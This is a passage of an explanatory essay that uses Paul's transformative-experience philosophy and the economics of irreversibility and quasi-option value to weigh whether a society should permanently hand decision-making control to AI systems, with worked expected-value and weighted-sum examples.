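# Choosing for revelation, and the option value lost when control is handed to AI for good

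## What is being chosen when control is handed to AI for good?

When people hand control to artificial intelligence (AI), AI systems make the decisions that steer an economy, a state or a whole society, and people no longer overrule them. The handover is irrevocable if people cannot later undo it. Research in philosophy and economics bears on whether anyone should ever agree to an irrevocable handover. Philosophers have asked, especially since 2014, how a person can rationally choose a new kind of life when only living it would show what it is like. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, has answered that the wish to find out can be reason enough. Economists have studied since 1974 what people lose when they take an irreversible step before they know the relevant facts, and they answer that people lose the chance to learn first and choose again. Nobody appears to have applied the two answers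 together to AI, so the steps that join them here are inferences and carry less authority than either literature.

### What counts as handing over control

Most uses of AI do not hand over this kind of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI systems with calculators. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to understand the problem well enough to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do the sum and also judge when and how it applies. This suggests a rough test of whether control has been handed over. A finance ministry whose officials read an AI system's forecast and then write the budget is using a tool. If the system writes the budget, and neither the ministry nor parliament can reject it, the country has handed over control of its budget. Handing over control of society means handing over enough decisions like that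 one to determine the society's direction.

A right to overrule AI means little if nobody can use it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI labour will probably be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. An official who approves a thousand decisions a day that she cannot assess has only nominal control. They also argue that people steer their societies both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and indirectly, because economies and states have always needed human work and thought to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so ordinary people push the economy toward what they want merely by earning and spending. A complete handover would end both kinds of influence, though elections could continue if the winners had nothing left to decide.

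Who decides and how well people live are separate questions. Kulveit and colleagues describe one outcome in which people keep considerable wealth while their say in economic decisions dwindles. They count even that as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals of its own choosing, but someone else might think the prosperity made up for it. If the definition of a handover already included a bad result, there would be nothing left to weigh. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with gradual disempowerment, their term for a loss of control that builds up piecemeal without anyone choosing it. A deliberate handover is easier to think about because someone is in a position to accept or refuse it.

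### Four courses of action

That somebody has at least four options.

| Course | What people do now | What they can find out | What they can still do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | Keep control and bind themselves to keep it | What research and ordinary use of AI tools show | Nothing; they have settled the matter |
| Wait | Keep control and leave the matter open | The same | Take any of the other three courses |
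| Reversible trial | Let AI systems decide, but keep the power to end the arrangement | What life under AI decisions is like while a way back exists | End the trial, extend it or make it permanent |
| Irrevocable handover | Let AI systems decide, with no way back | What life is like with no way back | Nothing; the decision is no longer theirs |

A society that has ruled out handing control to AI looks just like one that is waiting to decide, until new information arrives that only the waiting society may act on. Economists make the same distinction in a standard problem about a forest. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, the decision maker can clear the forest for farmland now, commit to preserving it forever, or leave it standing and decide later.

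The forest problem does not include the option of a reversible trial, and the nearest source for one is advice about private life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested in 2006 that people facing a very big decision should try to make the change less abrupt and put off the point of no return. A couple unsure about marriage might move in together first, which gives each of them a way out. Whether a society can do something similar with AI is a much harder question, but a reversible trial should be counted among the options.

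### Expected value

To compare options with uncertain results, decision theorists usually calculate an expected value. They multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a small example, a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning. A win brings in $105 and a loss costs the $100, so the expected value of the bet is

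0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50.

Not betting is worth zero, so a person who wants the highest expected value takes the bet. A more cautious person might compare only the worst result of each option, a rule known as maximin, and keep the money.

For the bet, the bookmaker supplies the payoffs and a forecaster supplies the odds, but an irrevocable handover comes with neither. There is no record of earlier handovers from which to estimate the odds, and people would disagree about whether the value of living in an AI-run society is even positive. Expected value is still the natural starting point, because both literatures are largely about what the simple sum gets wrong or leaves out when people apply it to such a decision.

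### Degrees of irreversibility

As Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, every decision is irreversible in one sense, because time is linear. A man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm have two more useful ideas in mind. One is the loss of flexibility, which economists can in principle price. The other is the loss of something different in kind from whatever might replace it, such as a species. Both could apply to handing control to AI. People would lose the ability to choose again, and they might also lose self-government, which some of them value as a good of its own kind and would not trade for an equal amount of comfort. A calculation that priced the lost flexibility correctly could still leave out the loss of self-government.

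In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) treat a decision as reversible in practice if people can readily alter its consequences with negligible losses. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month, but one who builds too large a factory cannot get the money back. Their other example is Yellowstone National Park, where the same underground heat could feed the geysers or drive power stations. A society that protects the geysers can later repeal the law and build the power stations, but if it builds them first, the geysers eventually stop and no later law can restart them. Keeping human control is like protecting the park. People who keep control can give it up later, at least while the offer stands, but those who give it up may not be able to get it back.

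Many cases fall between the monthly production run and the geysers. Fisher and Krutilla suggest looking at how much restoration would cost, how long it would take and how authentic the result would be. Removing a dam does not bring back the old valley, because sediment has settled on its floor and the banks may have slid into the reservoir. A tropical forest may take several generations to grow back, and even then satisfy only less discriminating visitors.

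Control over a society could be hard to restore in all of these ways. The return cost is whatever people must spend or lose to take control back. It is low in a well-designed trial, but it would rise if people forgot how to do the work AI systems had taken over, or if the institutions that once made decisions had dissolved. Fisher and Krutilla mention dying arts and crafts as a loss of options for a society, and the craft of governing could presumably die out in the same way. If a parliament met again after sixty years and none of its members had ever passed a budget, it might be restored only in the sense that the regrown forest is.

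In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of these terms and found that about three quarters did not define them. They distinguish two meanings. A change is categorically irreversible if it can never be reversed, as with extinction. It is relatively irreversible if it cannot be reversed on a timescale that matters to people, though it might be over a longer one. A handover would be categorically irrevocable if AI systems could and would defeat every attempt to regain control. If regaining control would take three hundred years, the handover would be only relatively irrevocable, though the difference would matter little to people alive when it began.

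A choice can also be irreversible in a way that has nothing to do with who holds power. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, observes that a person can sometimes undo an action without undoing what the experience did to her. Moving to a country with a very different culture might be an example. The emigrant can move home again, but she returns with different concerns and a different sense of what is normal, and Paul calls such an experience effectively irreversible for that reason. By the same reasoning, humans could take back every power after a trial of AI control and still want different things than they did before it.

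### Two reasons for wanting to know

The football bet also shows why the timing of information matters. Suppose we extend the example so that the bettor can learn the result before placing the bet. She would then bet only if the team was going to win, and the expected value would rise from $2.50 to 0.5 × 105 = $52.50. The information would be worth $50 to her because it would let her avoid losing bets. This is the instrumental value of information, the value it has because it can change a later decision. If she learns the result after the bet is final, the information has no instrumental value for that bet.

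She may want the news anyway. Fans want to know how a match ended even when they have no money on it, and many people want to know what is at the bottom of the ocean without planning to go there. Information that people want for its own sake has intrinsic value for them. A discovery can have both intrinsic and instrumental value, and in everyday life nobody needs to separate the two. With an irrevocable choice it is essential to separate them, because the choice can destroy the instrumental value and leave the intrinsic value untouched.

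Philosophers have written about the intrinsic side. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul drew attention to experiences that teach a person something she could not have known without them and that also change her core preferences. Her example is an offer from Dracula, open for one night only, to become a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but becoming vampires may have changed the desires they judge by. Her real cases include having a child, joining the military and emigrating. Somebody facing such a choice doesn't know the outcome's subjective value, meaning the value it would have for her in virtue of what it is like to live it, so she cannot calculate its expected value. Paul therefore proposes that she choose for revelation, to find out what the new life is like and who she becomes in it. The value she places on that discovery, whether the life turns out good or bad,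 is its revelatory value. Earlier work includes David Lewis on what experience teaches and Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul with the recent surge of interest.

The economists' work concerns the instrumental side. It goes back to two 1974 papers, one by Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Arrow, Fisher and Henry saw that comparing the expected value of developing a forest with the expected value of preserving it, as economists still ordinarily do, leaves out the possibility of waiting to see what the forest is worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity to some extent. They called the value of being able to learn before deciding quasi-option value, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a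 closely related idea for business investment in 1994. According to the OECD chapter, however, waiting is worthwhile only if further information can resolve the ignorance.

That condition makes the AI case awkward. People might most want to learn what it is like to live in an AI-run society for good, when nobody can call it off. A trial cannot quite show them this, because somebody can still end it. Only an irrevocable handover would show it in full, and people would then be like the bettor who hears the result after the bet is final. They might use what they learned to adapt to their new circumstances, but they could not use it to decide whether to hand over control. People who wait keep that choice, but if they learn too little about life after a handover while they wait, they may keep it for a long time without becoming any better at making it.

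## What does it mean to choose a new life in order to discover it?

Paul recommends choosing for revelation because she thinks the usual comparison of expected values fails when the new life is different enough from the old one. People ordinarily make that comparison by imagining what each future would be like for them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) accepts that a decision can be rational even if it rests on rough estimates and some mistaken beliefs, but argues that before certain experiences people cannot make even a rough estimate.

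### The missing value

Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to an audience of scientists, gives a choice of breakfast as her simplest case. A diner in Thailand can order ripe pineapple, which she has eaten before and likes, or ripe durian, which she has never tried. Some people who have tried durian call it the king of fruits, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. None of this tells the diner how durian will taste to her. She can put a value on the pineapple but not on the durian, so she cannot say which she would enjoy more.

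The football bettor does not know the result, but she knows what each result would bring her. The diner does not know what the durian would bring her, and a more cautious decision rule such as maximin will not help, because to follow it she would have to know how bad the worst durian could be. Paul's 2015 paper makes the same argument about Vegemite, an Australian spread, and contrasts it with an unfamiliar restaurant in the Midwest where a customer plays it safe by ordering steak instead of an odd seafood dish. That customer has eaten good and bad seafood before, so she can at least picture the worst. Somebody new to Vegemite could list two outcomes, that it tastes delicious and that it tastes disgusting, but she cannot picture the worst because she does not know how strong the delight or disgust would be.

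The idea behind these examples comes from a 1986 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything science can teach her about colour. When she finally sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Jackson was arguing about whether the physical facts are all the facts there are. Paul needs only the more modest point that people can learn some things only through experience, and she calls experiences of this kind epistemically transformative. She adds that Mary cannot tell beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her, and so cannot put a value on leaving the room.

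Paul thinks people considering a first child are in Mary's position. Their attachment to one particular child will matter most to them, and that child does not exist yet. Looking after a niece can teach them how to change a nappy but not what that attachment is like. They might guess correctly that they will love being parents, but Paul would count that as luck, because they had no grounds for the guess. They can estimate some of the consequences, such as the expense, but Paul argues that the consequences they cannot estimate may be good or bad enough to outweigh all of those.

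Not everyone accepts that the value is missing. Villiger (2024), in a survey article also called *Transformative Experience*, finds three assumptions in Paul's argument: that people have real values in mind and consult them when they choose, that they care what an outcome would be like to live through, and that they must learn this by imagining the outcome for themselves. Critics have attacked the third most. Several grant that nobody can imagine being a vampire but think parenthood has enough in common with familiar experiences to give people some idea of it. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. They may predict both poorly, but if their predictions are good enough to choose by, they can compare outcomes in the usual way and don't need to choose for revelation instead.

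### The changed chooser

Breakfast changes the diner's opinion about fruit but not their other preferences. Becoming a vampire changes those too, and becoming a parent usually does. Paul calls these experiences personally transformative, and the change in preferences creates a difficulty that better predictions would not remove.

In the 2014 talk, Paul describes a woman who loves her life without children and has no desire for any. Suppose all the research and all her friends agree that, once she had a child, she would rate parenthood far above her current life. She should have the child if she wants to maximise her satisfaction, but not if she wants to respect her present preferences. The later satisfaction would be real, but it would arise partly because having the child had changed what she wants. She therefore has to decide which set of preferences should count, and she cannot settle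 that by maximising expected value.

She could set her own feelings aside and go by the statistics. Paul considers this in the 2015 paper. She divides parents into those who are better off than they would have been without children and those who are worse off, and divides childless people into those who are better or worse off than they would have been with children. If far more parents were better off than worse off, and few childless people were better off, the statistics would favor having a child. The surveys Paul cites do not support this. One analysis found that no group of parents reported greater emotional well-being than non-parents, although Paul calls the overall evidence mixed and controversial.

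Paul's main objection to relying on surveys doesn't depend on what they find. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, staying childless because the survey averages favour it. She then supposes that the averages favour having children, and imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, having a child for that reason. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because each woman follows the evidence and gives no weight to her own view of the life she will lead. A reader who thinks Sally and Anne are being sensible will see much less need for Paul's solution.

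### Discovery as the outcome

Paul keeps the model of rational choice and redescribes the outcomes. The diner does not know whether she would like durian, but she can know whether she wants to find out. Similarly, a woman deciding whether to have a child can know whether she wants to find out what having one would be like.

| Option | The usual comparison | The choice for revelation |
|---|---|---|
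| Order durian | A taste she cannot put a value on | She discovers what durian tastes like |
| Order pineapple | A taste she knows and likes | She does not discover it |
| Have a child | A life she cannot put a value on, and new preferences to judge it by | She discovers what being a parent is like and who she becomes |
| Remain childless | A life she knows, though she cannot know what she is missing | She does not discover it and stays who she is |

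Each pair in the middle column includes an unknown value, so the woman cannot rank the two options. She can rank the options in the right-hand column by asking whether she wants the discovery. This works only if she leaves out how much she will enjoy the taste of the durian, because counting it would bring back the unknown value. Leaving it out matters little when she is choosing breakfast, but whether people may leave so much out of a larger choice is one of the main points on which critics have challenged Paul.

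For choices that change the chooser, liking new experiences is not enough, because the experience may change that liking too. Paul concedes this in the 2014 book, as Ulusoy (2018) reports in *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest*. An adventurous woman might have a child partly for the adventure and find that she now wants only quiet evenings. Paul therefore requires that the chooser also want to discover her new self and whatever preferences it brings. This is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

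*Choosing to be changed*, a paper on the ethics of transforming oneself, quotes Paul's condition for choosing a new life in order to discover it: "you must prefer to discover whether and how your preferences will change." Someone deciding whether to let Dracula make her a vampire has to ask whether she wants to find out what she would care about once she no longer cared about human things, not just whether she would enjoy drinking blood. Someone considering parenthood asks the same kind of question about a self whose life will revolve around a child.

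### Saying no, and being unhappy

It is equally rational for a person to decline a new life if she prefers not to discover whether and how her preferences would change. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) uses this point to defend people who choose not to have children against the charge that they do not know what is good for them. Even if they would be happier as parents, they may prefer to remain who they are. Paul quotes the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy. But according to the 2015 paper, someone who declines because she thinks she knows she would hate being a parent is deceiving herself, just as much as someone who has a child because she thinks she knows she will love it.

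A choice made for revelation can also be rational even if it turns out badly. *Choosing to be changed* gives the example of Julia, a doctor who has always lived and worked in a small English town and is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what the work would be like or how it would change her. On Paul's account, it is rational for her to go if she values finding out. Any sensible gamble can lose, but a gambler who loses gets nothing of what she wanted, whereas Julia would have learned what she went to learn even if she came home exhausted and grieving. Paul writes in the 2014 book that choices which bring hardship "are not without revelation", a line Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*.

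Revelatory value does not depend on how much pleasure or pain an experience contains. In her summary of the book, Paul says that what may really matter is what people make of an experience and what kind of person they become in response. Julia's discovery would not have been worth more as a discovery if the hospital had been cheerful. So if a happy life and a wretched one would be equally revealing, the wish for revelation gives no reason to prefer the happy one. Someone who wants to avoid the wretched life needs another reason, and Paul does not deny that people may have one.

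### Paul's own reservations

Paul has never claimed that curiosity is a good enough reason for every choice. In the 2014 talk she says that the diner may flip a coin or try the durian for the heck of it, because little is at stake at breakfast, but she immediately adds that the high-stakes cases are the ones that matter. The 2015 paper similarly says that a person might order an unknown dish as a fun, low-stakes gamble, but that the decision to have a child is not analogous. That paper does not offer revelation as the solution. It ends by concluding that the usual method fails, and Paul allows that people may be right to conclude that they should give moral considerations a larger role. According to Ulusoy, the book also calls for new decision models to handle transformation, so Paul did not regard her proposal as final.

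The proposal's scope depends on whether reasons other than revelation may count. *Choosing to be changed* distinguishes a strong version, on which revelation is the only rational basis for a transformative choice, from a weak one. On the weak version, a person who wants to choose by what her future would be like can appeal only to the value of discovering it, but she may also have other kinds of reasons. For example, a queen whose kingdom needs an heir has a reason to have a child that has nothing to do with discovery. Paul accepts the weak version, although the paper criticizes her for emphasizing lived experience so much that readers may attribute the strong one to her. In her 2019 reply, Paul says that objective moral values must play a role in who people choose to become. She is interested in the choices that moral considerations leave open.

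In the same reply, she restates the proposal, saying that a transformative choice is about "which future self you want to discover." The 2014 book, as quoted in The Marginalian (2017), already advised people to choose by whether they want to discover who they will become. But the restatement puts less emphasis on the new experience and more on the person who will have it. Julia might be very curious about work in a war zone and still not want to become the sort of person who is used to it. Under the 2019 version, her curiosity would not be enough. The restatement also makes refusal look less like a lack of curiosity, since someone who refuses is choosing her present self.

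Paul also discusses a suggestion by the psychologists John McCoy and Tomer Ullman about why such decisions are agonising. They imagine a decision-making machine that, like a person, cannot work out the values of its options. The machine would not agonise, so the missing values cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that people agonise because choosing one life closes off others they could not explore first. Economists would recognise this loss of options, but Paul treats it as a source of anguish and does not try to measure its value.

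### From one life to a society

Paul mentions AI briefly in the same reply. She writes that an AI that could surpass anything a human could do would bring many unknowns, and she asks how people are to decide whether to create one and how they would control it. She does not suggest that they choose for revelation, so what follows is an inference from her proposal.

Suppose a society is considering handing control to AI permanently. Its citizens cannot say how good life would be afterward, and they expect that it would change what they care about. Many people know something about having no say, because they have lived under governments they could not vote out, but nobody has lived in a society run by AI systems. Following Paul, the citizens would ask whether they want to discover what such a life is like and what kind of people they would become in it. A handover could be rational if they do,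 and keeping control would be just as rational if they would rather not know. If life after the handover turned out miserable, that alone would not show that they had chosen irrationally.

In this version, the chooser is a society rather than one person. The diner who wonders about durian is the same person who eats it and finds out. A society has no single point of view from which to experience life, and it has millions of citizens, not all of whom want the discovery. An eighty-year-old could vote for a handover and die within the year, while a child born a decade later would spend a lifetime finding out what it was like. Paul writes that neither experts nor anyone else should decide for you what kind of person to be. A national decision would decide much of that for everyone who voted the other way.

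Handing control to AI may also be irreversible. Paul's proposal could still apply, because her own examples, becoming a vampire and having a child, are irreversible too. But they differ in what remains possible after a refusal. A person who turns Dracula down loses the chance forever. People who decide against a child keep their current selves, Paul says, "at least for the time being", and can change their minds for some years. Paul describes the choice for revelation as one between discovering and not discovering, without waiting as a separate option. If a society can still accept the offer next year, it is in the same position as people deciding whether to have a child, and its citizens might very much want to discover life under AI yet have no reason to begin today.

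Finality also affects how people can respond to what they discover. For Paul, choosing revelation includes choosing how to form oneself in response to what one learns. New parents who find that they have changed can still make many decisions, such as whether to have another child and how much to work. After an irrevocable handover to AI, people could respond in their private lives, but they could no longer change the direction of their society.

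## Is the wish to discover a good enough reason for a choice this large?

Paul suggests that people may choose an unknown life in order to discover it. Villiger reports that this idea found little favour, and that most replies to Paul instead dispute whether the value of the new life is really unknown. The critics who do discuss discovery tend to accept that curiosity is a reason to act, but doubt that it is strong enough for choices on which much else depends. Permanently handing control to AI would be a very large choice of that kind.

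### When other things are at stake

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, agrees with Paul about the diner who has never tried durian, provided that the fruit is safe and nothing of moral importance depends on the meal. Joining a war or becoming a vampire is different, because the war may be unjust and a vampire has to drink human blood. Even having a child creates a person whose happiness matters, and perhaps a long line of descendants with carbon footprints. Bykvist thinks that people who said they had done such things to find out how it felt would usually sound "frivolous and self-absorbed". Paul could restrict her proposal to cases where only the experience matters, but Bykvist doubts this would leave many life-changing decisions.

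Paul replied that she is concerned with choices that morality does not settle. Her example is a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would let him see. He could watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would lose the keen hearing and bodily awareness that he uses to get around, and his new sight would not make up for the loss. Because no moral rule settles which life he should prefer, he wants to know what each would be like, and Paul denies that this wish is selfish or trivial.

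Her reply works well for the blind man, whose gains and losses are mostly his own. But people considering handing control to AI would first have to ask whether the systems would treat minorities fairly, whether they would start or prevent wars, and what they would leave for people not yet born. The answers might settle the matter, regardless of what anyone wished to discover.

### Wanting to know

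Bykvist also doubts that people value discovery in the way Paul describes. Paul says that revelation has subjective value, which depends on what an outcome is like to live through. Taken literally, this means that the diner cares about how it feels to find out what durian tastes like, apart from the taste itself. Bykvist says that he and many normal people want to know what durian tastes like and don't care how it feels to find out.

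If people did care about the feeling of discovery, they would need to know beforehand what it was like, or Paul's original problem would return. Bykvist, who has tried Vegemite and become a parent, found that the two discoveries felt quite different. Paul could answer that discoveries are similar enough for a rough estimate. But people could then estimate what parenthood is like in the same way, from what they already know of lost sleep, love and devotion to somebody vulnerable, and Paul's proposal would be unnecessary.

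Bykvist suggests a simpler account: a discovery has value for someone because she wants to know the thing, however it feels to know it. This fits the way people talk about curiosity. It also makes discovery one of the aims people already weigh, so he concludes that nobody needs to recast the decision as Paul does. A woman considering a child can ask how much she wants to know what parenthood is like, and also whether having a child would be prudent and right. Paul answers that she is concerned with the value of living one life rather than another, not with sensations as such. This reply corrects a narrow reading of her view, but it does not explain how anyone could know the subjective value of a discovery before making it.

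Another difficulty comes from Paul's own argument that the unknown experience of having a child could outweigh known consequences such as the expense. Villiger reports that critics ask why that experience could not also outweigh the value of discovery, and that nobody has yet given a reason. Suppose a woman values finding out what motherhood is like at 10 on some scale, and life as a mother could be worth anything from −100 to 100. If she may ignore that range when she weighs the value of discovery, it is hard to see why she must consider it when she weighs the expense.

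Bykvist's account also requires people to ask why they want to know. Someone may want to taste durian because she expects to like it, because she could then advise her friends, or because she wants to seem daring. Similarly, a citizen who says she wants to find out what life under AI is like may want this because she expects it to be good. Her reason is then only as strong as her evidence for that expectation. If she would still want to find out after learning that life under AI was dreary, she is curious in the way Paul's proposal requires.

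### Two unknown lives

In most of Paul's examples, one of the options is familiar. Capps (2018) argues in *Even Worse Than It Seems* that the debate has considered only choices between a transformative experience and the status quo, and that choosing among several transformative experiences is a further problem, which he calls the selection problem. Suppose a young woman can join the army or enter a convent. Either life would teach her something new and change what she wants, so a general liking for discovery gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

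Villiger lists this as one of the three main objections to revelatory value and credits all three jointly to several critics, including the philosopher Agnes Callard. Ulusoy makes the same objection in a master's thesis, using the example of a breakfast where a taste for new experiences can't settle whether to try durian or Vegemite.

In her 2019 reply, Paul does say that people choosing between transformative options must choose to discover one kind of life over another. People do have such preferences. The young woman may long to know what a convent is like and have no wish to know what war is like. But she presumably prefers the convent because of what she has heard about it and what she already cares about. If so, those things explain her choice at least as much as curiosity does.

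Callard's view gives such partial knowledge a larger role. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of her book, Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both assume that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change unfolds by itself, while Callard is interested in how people work their way gradually toward caring about something new. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) illustrates the kind of reason involved with a music appreciation class. A student who enrols must already care somewhat about classical music, but she does not yet fully grasp its value and hopes the class will teach her. Philosophers call a partly grasped reason like hers proleptic. Such a reason can favour one unknown over another, because the student may have some feeling for music and none for sculpture. She can also drop the class if nothing comes of it,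 whereas a society that irrevocably handed control to AI would have to commit itself at the start.

Ranking discoveries is an especially serious problem with AI because both options may be unfamiliar. A country might keep its parliament in charge while AI systems come to do most of the paid work within twenty years. Its citizens would discover a life that nobody had lived before, and it would probably change what they wanted. A neighbouring country that handed over control would make a different discovery, but people in the first country would also find out what a world with advanced AI is like.

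Curiosity about AI in general is no reason to hand over control, because the handover adds only what people would learn from no longer having the final say. If a citizen valued everything she would discover after a handover at 10, and everything she would discover without one at 8, her curiosity would favor the handover by only 2. Curiosity could also be a reason to keep control, since she might be more curious about what people would do with AI if they stayed in charge.

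### Who is choosing

Paul requires people to want the new preferences as well as the new experience, but Ulusoy argues that even this is not enough to justify the change. A man who is tired of his life and curious about fatherhood could satisfy his wish for a change by emigrating instead. He also cannot tell from his curiosity whether being a father is worth giving up the frequent travel he now enjoys, which Ulusoy likens to comparing apples and oranges. Paul concedes part of this in her 2014 book, where she says, in a passage Ulusoy quotes, that the "higher-order worry about which preferences to respect" remains even for someone who values revelation.

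He cannot settle the matter by predicting that he will be glad afterwards. In her 2019 reply, Paul imagines that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy, and says this would be no reason to have one. People who had lost the desire to govern themselves might similarly report that they did not miss it. Their contentment would matter, but it could not show that they had been right to give up control.

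*Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017) suggests that people start from who they already are. McQueen calls a person's values, commitments and social roles their practical identity. Julia, an English doctor deciding whether to work in Syria, values being a doctor and wants to help people in need, so she has a reason to go whatever the work turns out to be like. McQueen compares her to someone who misses a football match to comfort a friend whose mother has died. He does it because being a good friend requires it, without first imagining how each evening would feel.

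Going to Syria might change Julia's values. McQueen replies that she can act with integrity on the values she holds now, and asks why changes she can neither predict nor control should matter to her decision. This is a reasonable answer for Julia, who can probably come home if she was wrong about herself, but it is less reassuring for someone who cannot leave once their values have changed.

A society's practical identity is less unified than a person's, but its members may share commitments. Citizens whose grandparents fought for the vote may feel bound to keep control even if life under AI would be comfortable. Others, who care above all about ending hunger, may feel bound to hand control to AI systems if they have good evidence that those systems would end hunger and people would not. Each group could defend its choice without mentioning discovery.

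McQueen also objects that discovery is often an unacceptable reason to give the people affected. If a woman asks her husband why he married her, she will not be satisfied to hear that he wanted to find out what marriage was like. A child might hope that her parents had her because they wanted someone to love and thought they could look after her. McQueen does not object to curiosity as a small part of the motive, and admits that someone who joins the army purely to learn what battle is like can use Paul's method, though even then the decision may seem to lack depth.

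Paul can reply that she allows other reasons alongside discovery. That helps only if the other reasons provide most of the justification, since the husband's answer would hardly improve if he added that the flat was also convenient. A government that had handed control to AI would face the same demand for justification from everyone living with the result. If it said it had expected fewer deaths from disease, people could examine and dispute the forecast. But voters' curiosity would be a reason that took no account of those who had suffered from the handover.

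### What people say they do

In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) report a series of studies on how important people consider various criteria when making transformative decisions. What an outcome would be like to experience often played only a minor role. People based their decision primarily on revelatory value in just one case, the choice to become a vampire. Reuter and Messerli point out that these findings do not show whether people should rely on revelatory value.

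The exception is the imaginary case, which may be significant. Paul, drawing on McCoy and Ullman, notes that transformative decisions can seem fun to imagine but be agonising in real life. Someone who says today that she would love to see what an AI-run society is like may be thinking of it much as she thinks of becoming a vampire.

Reuter and Messerli also show how a person can sometimes choose rationally even though one of the values is unknown. Their example is a woman deciding whether to have a child. She gives a weight of 0.40 to what her partner wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what having a child would be like. Her partner is eager, which scores 1 for having a child and 0 against. Their finances are neither good nor bad, which scores 0.5 each way. Multiplying the weights by the scores she knows gives

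for a child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

against: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175.

The unknown experience can add at most 0.25 to the case against, which would raise it to 0.425. She can therefore rank having a child first without knowing what it would be like. This works whenever one option leads on the known criteria by more than the weight of the unknown criterion.

However, the sum assumes that the unknown experience has a fixed weight and a score between 0 and 1. Paul's argument allows no such limit, and Villiger defends her on this point. A fixed weight of 0.25 may be sensible for a couple who know many parents, but would be much harder to justify for life under AI, which nobody has experienced and which could be far better or worse than anything people know.

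Research on how people deliberate raises doubts about Paul's premise that they ordinarily make big decisions by comparing imagined futures. *How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies across the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Nigeria and Germany. People in all five countries relied mostly on simple strategies, and the outcomes were as satisfying as those of complex deliberation. Most people in the Western countries still recommended complex strategies to others, a gap the studies did not find elsewhere. Satisfaction is an imperfect test, though, because people judge a transformative experience by the preferences it gave them.

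Other work describes big decisions without testing discovery as a motive. An earlier paper by Hechtlinger and colleagues, *The psychology of life's most important decisions* (2024), is conceptual, according to the Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions*. Its framework treats irreversibility and the uncertain value of an experience as separate dimensions of a decision. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri (2023) asked 658 participants to describe and rate their ten biggest past and future decisions, to learn which are most common and what predicts a good one. All this research concerns people's own lives, so it is at best indirect evidence about what they would want for a whole society.

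### How much discovery could count

Bykvist and McQueen both allow the wish to discover to count as one reason among others, and McQueen suggests it could break a tie. Somebody who values both family life and travel may have good reasons for and against having a child. If she also enjoys novelty, she may let that decide. A society could use the wish to discover in the same way, though it might add little, as some invented figures show.

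| Consideration | Weight | Score for handing over | Score for keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material welfare | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-government | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Discovery | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The handover would lose by 0.46 to 0.49 if discovery were left out. Counting discovery makes it win, but the table favors the handover by assuming that people who keep control discover nothing. If the welfare score for handing over falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the score for keeping control rises to match, the handover loses by 0.47 to 0.53. Nobody could forecast welfare under AI accurately enough to rule out an error of that size. A society that cared more about discovery could give it a larger weight, but it would have to explain why curiosity should count for so much compared with safety and self-government.

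A tie can also reflect ignorance. The woman torn between family life and travel knows what she likes about each, but a society might score its two options equally only because it had no idea how good either was. Letting curiosity decide would then be rash if further information might show that one option was much better.

The discovery would also matter mostly to the first generation after a handover, who would live through the change and find out how it altered their preferences. Their grandchildren would know what life under AI was like but would have no earlier life to compare it with, so they would experience much less of what Paul means by revelation. Good or bad government would affect every generation. Suppose the discovery is worth 5 to each person in the first generation and nothing to anyone later, while bad government leaves each person worse off by 1 over a lifetime. If the generations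 are equal in size, the total loss matches the value of the discovery after five generations and exceeds it from then on. If the AI systems governed well, the benefits would accumulate in the same way and would be a much better reason for the handover than curiosity.

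## What is it worth to keep a choice open?

A government might expect an irrevocable handover of control to AI to do more good than harm and still be wise to wait. If it waits, it may learn that the AI systems would govern badly, and it can then refuse. The economic work that began with Arrow, Fisher and Henry shows how to estimate the value of being able to refuse and compare it with the benefits of acting at once.

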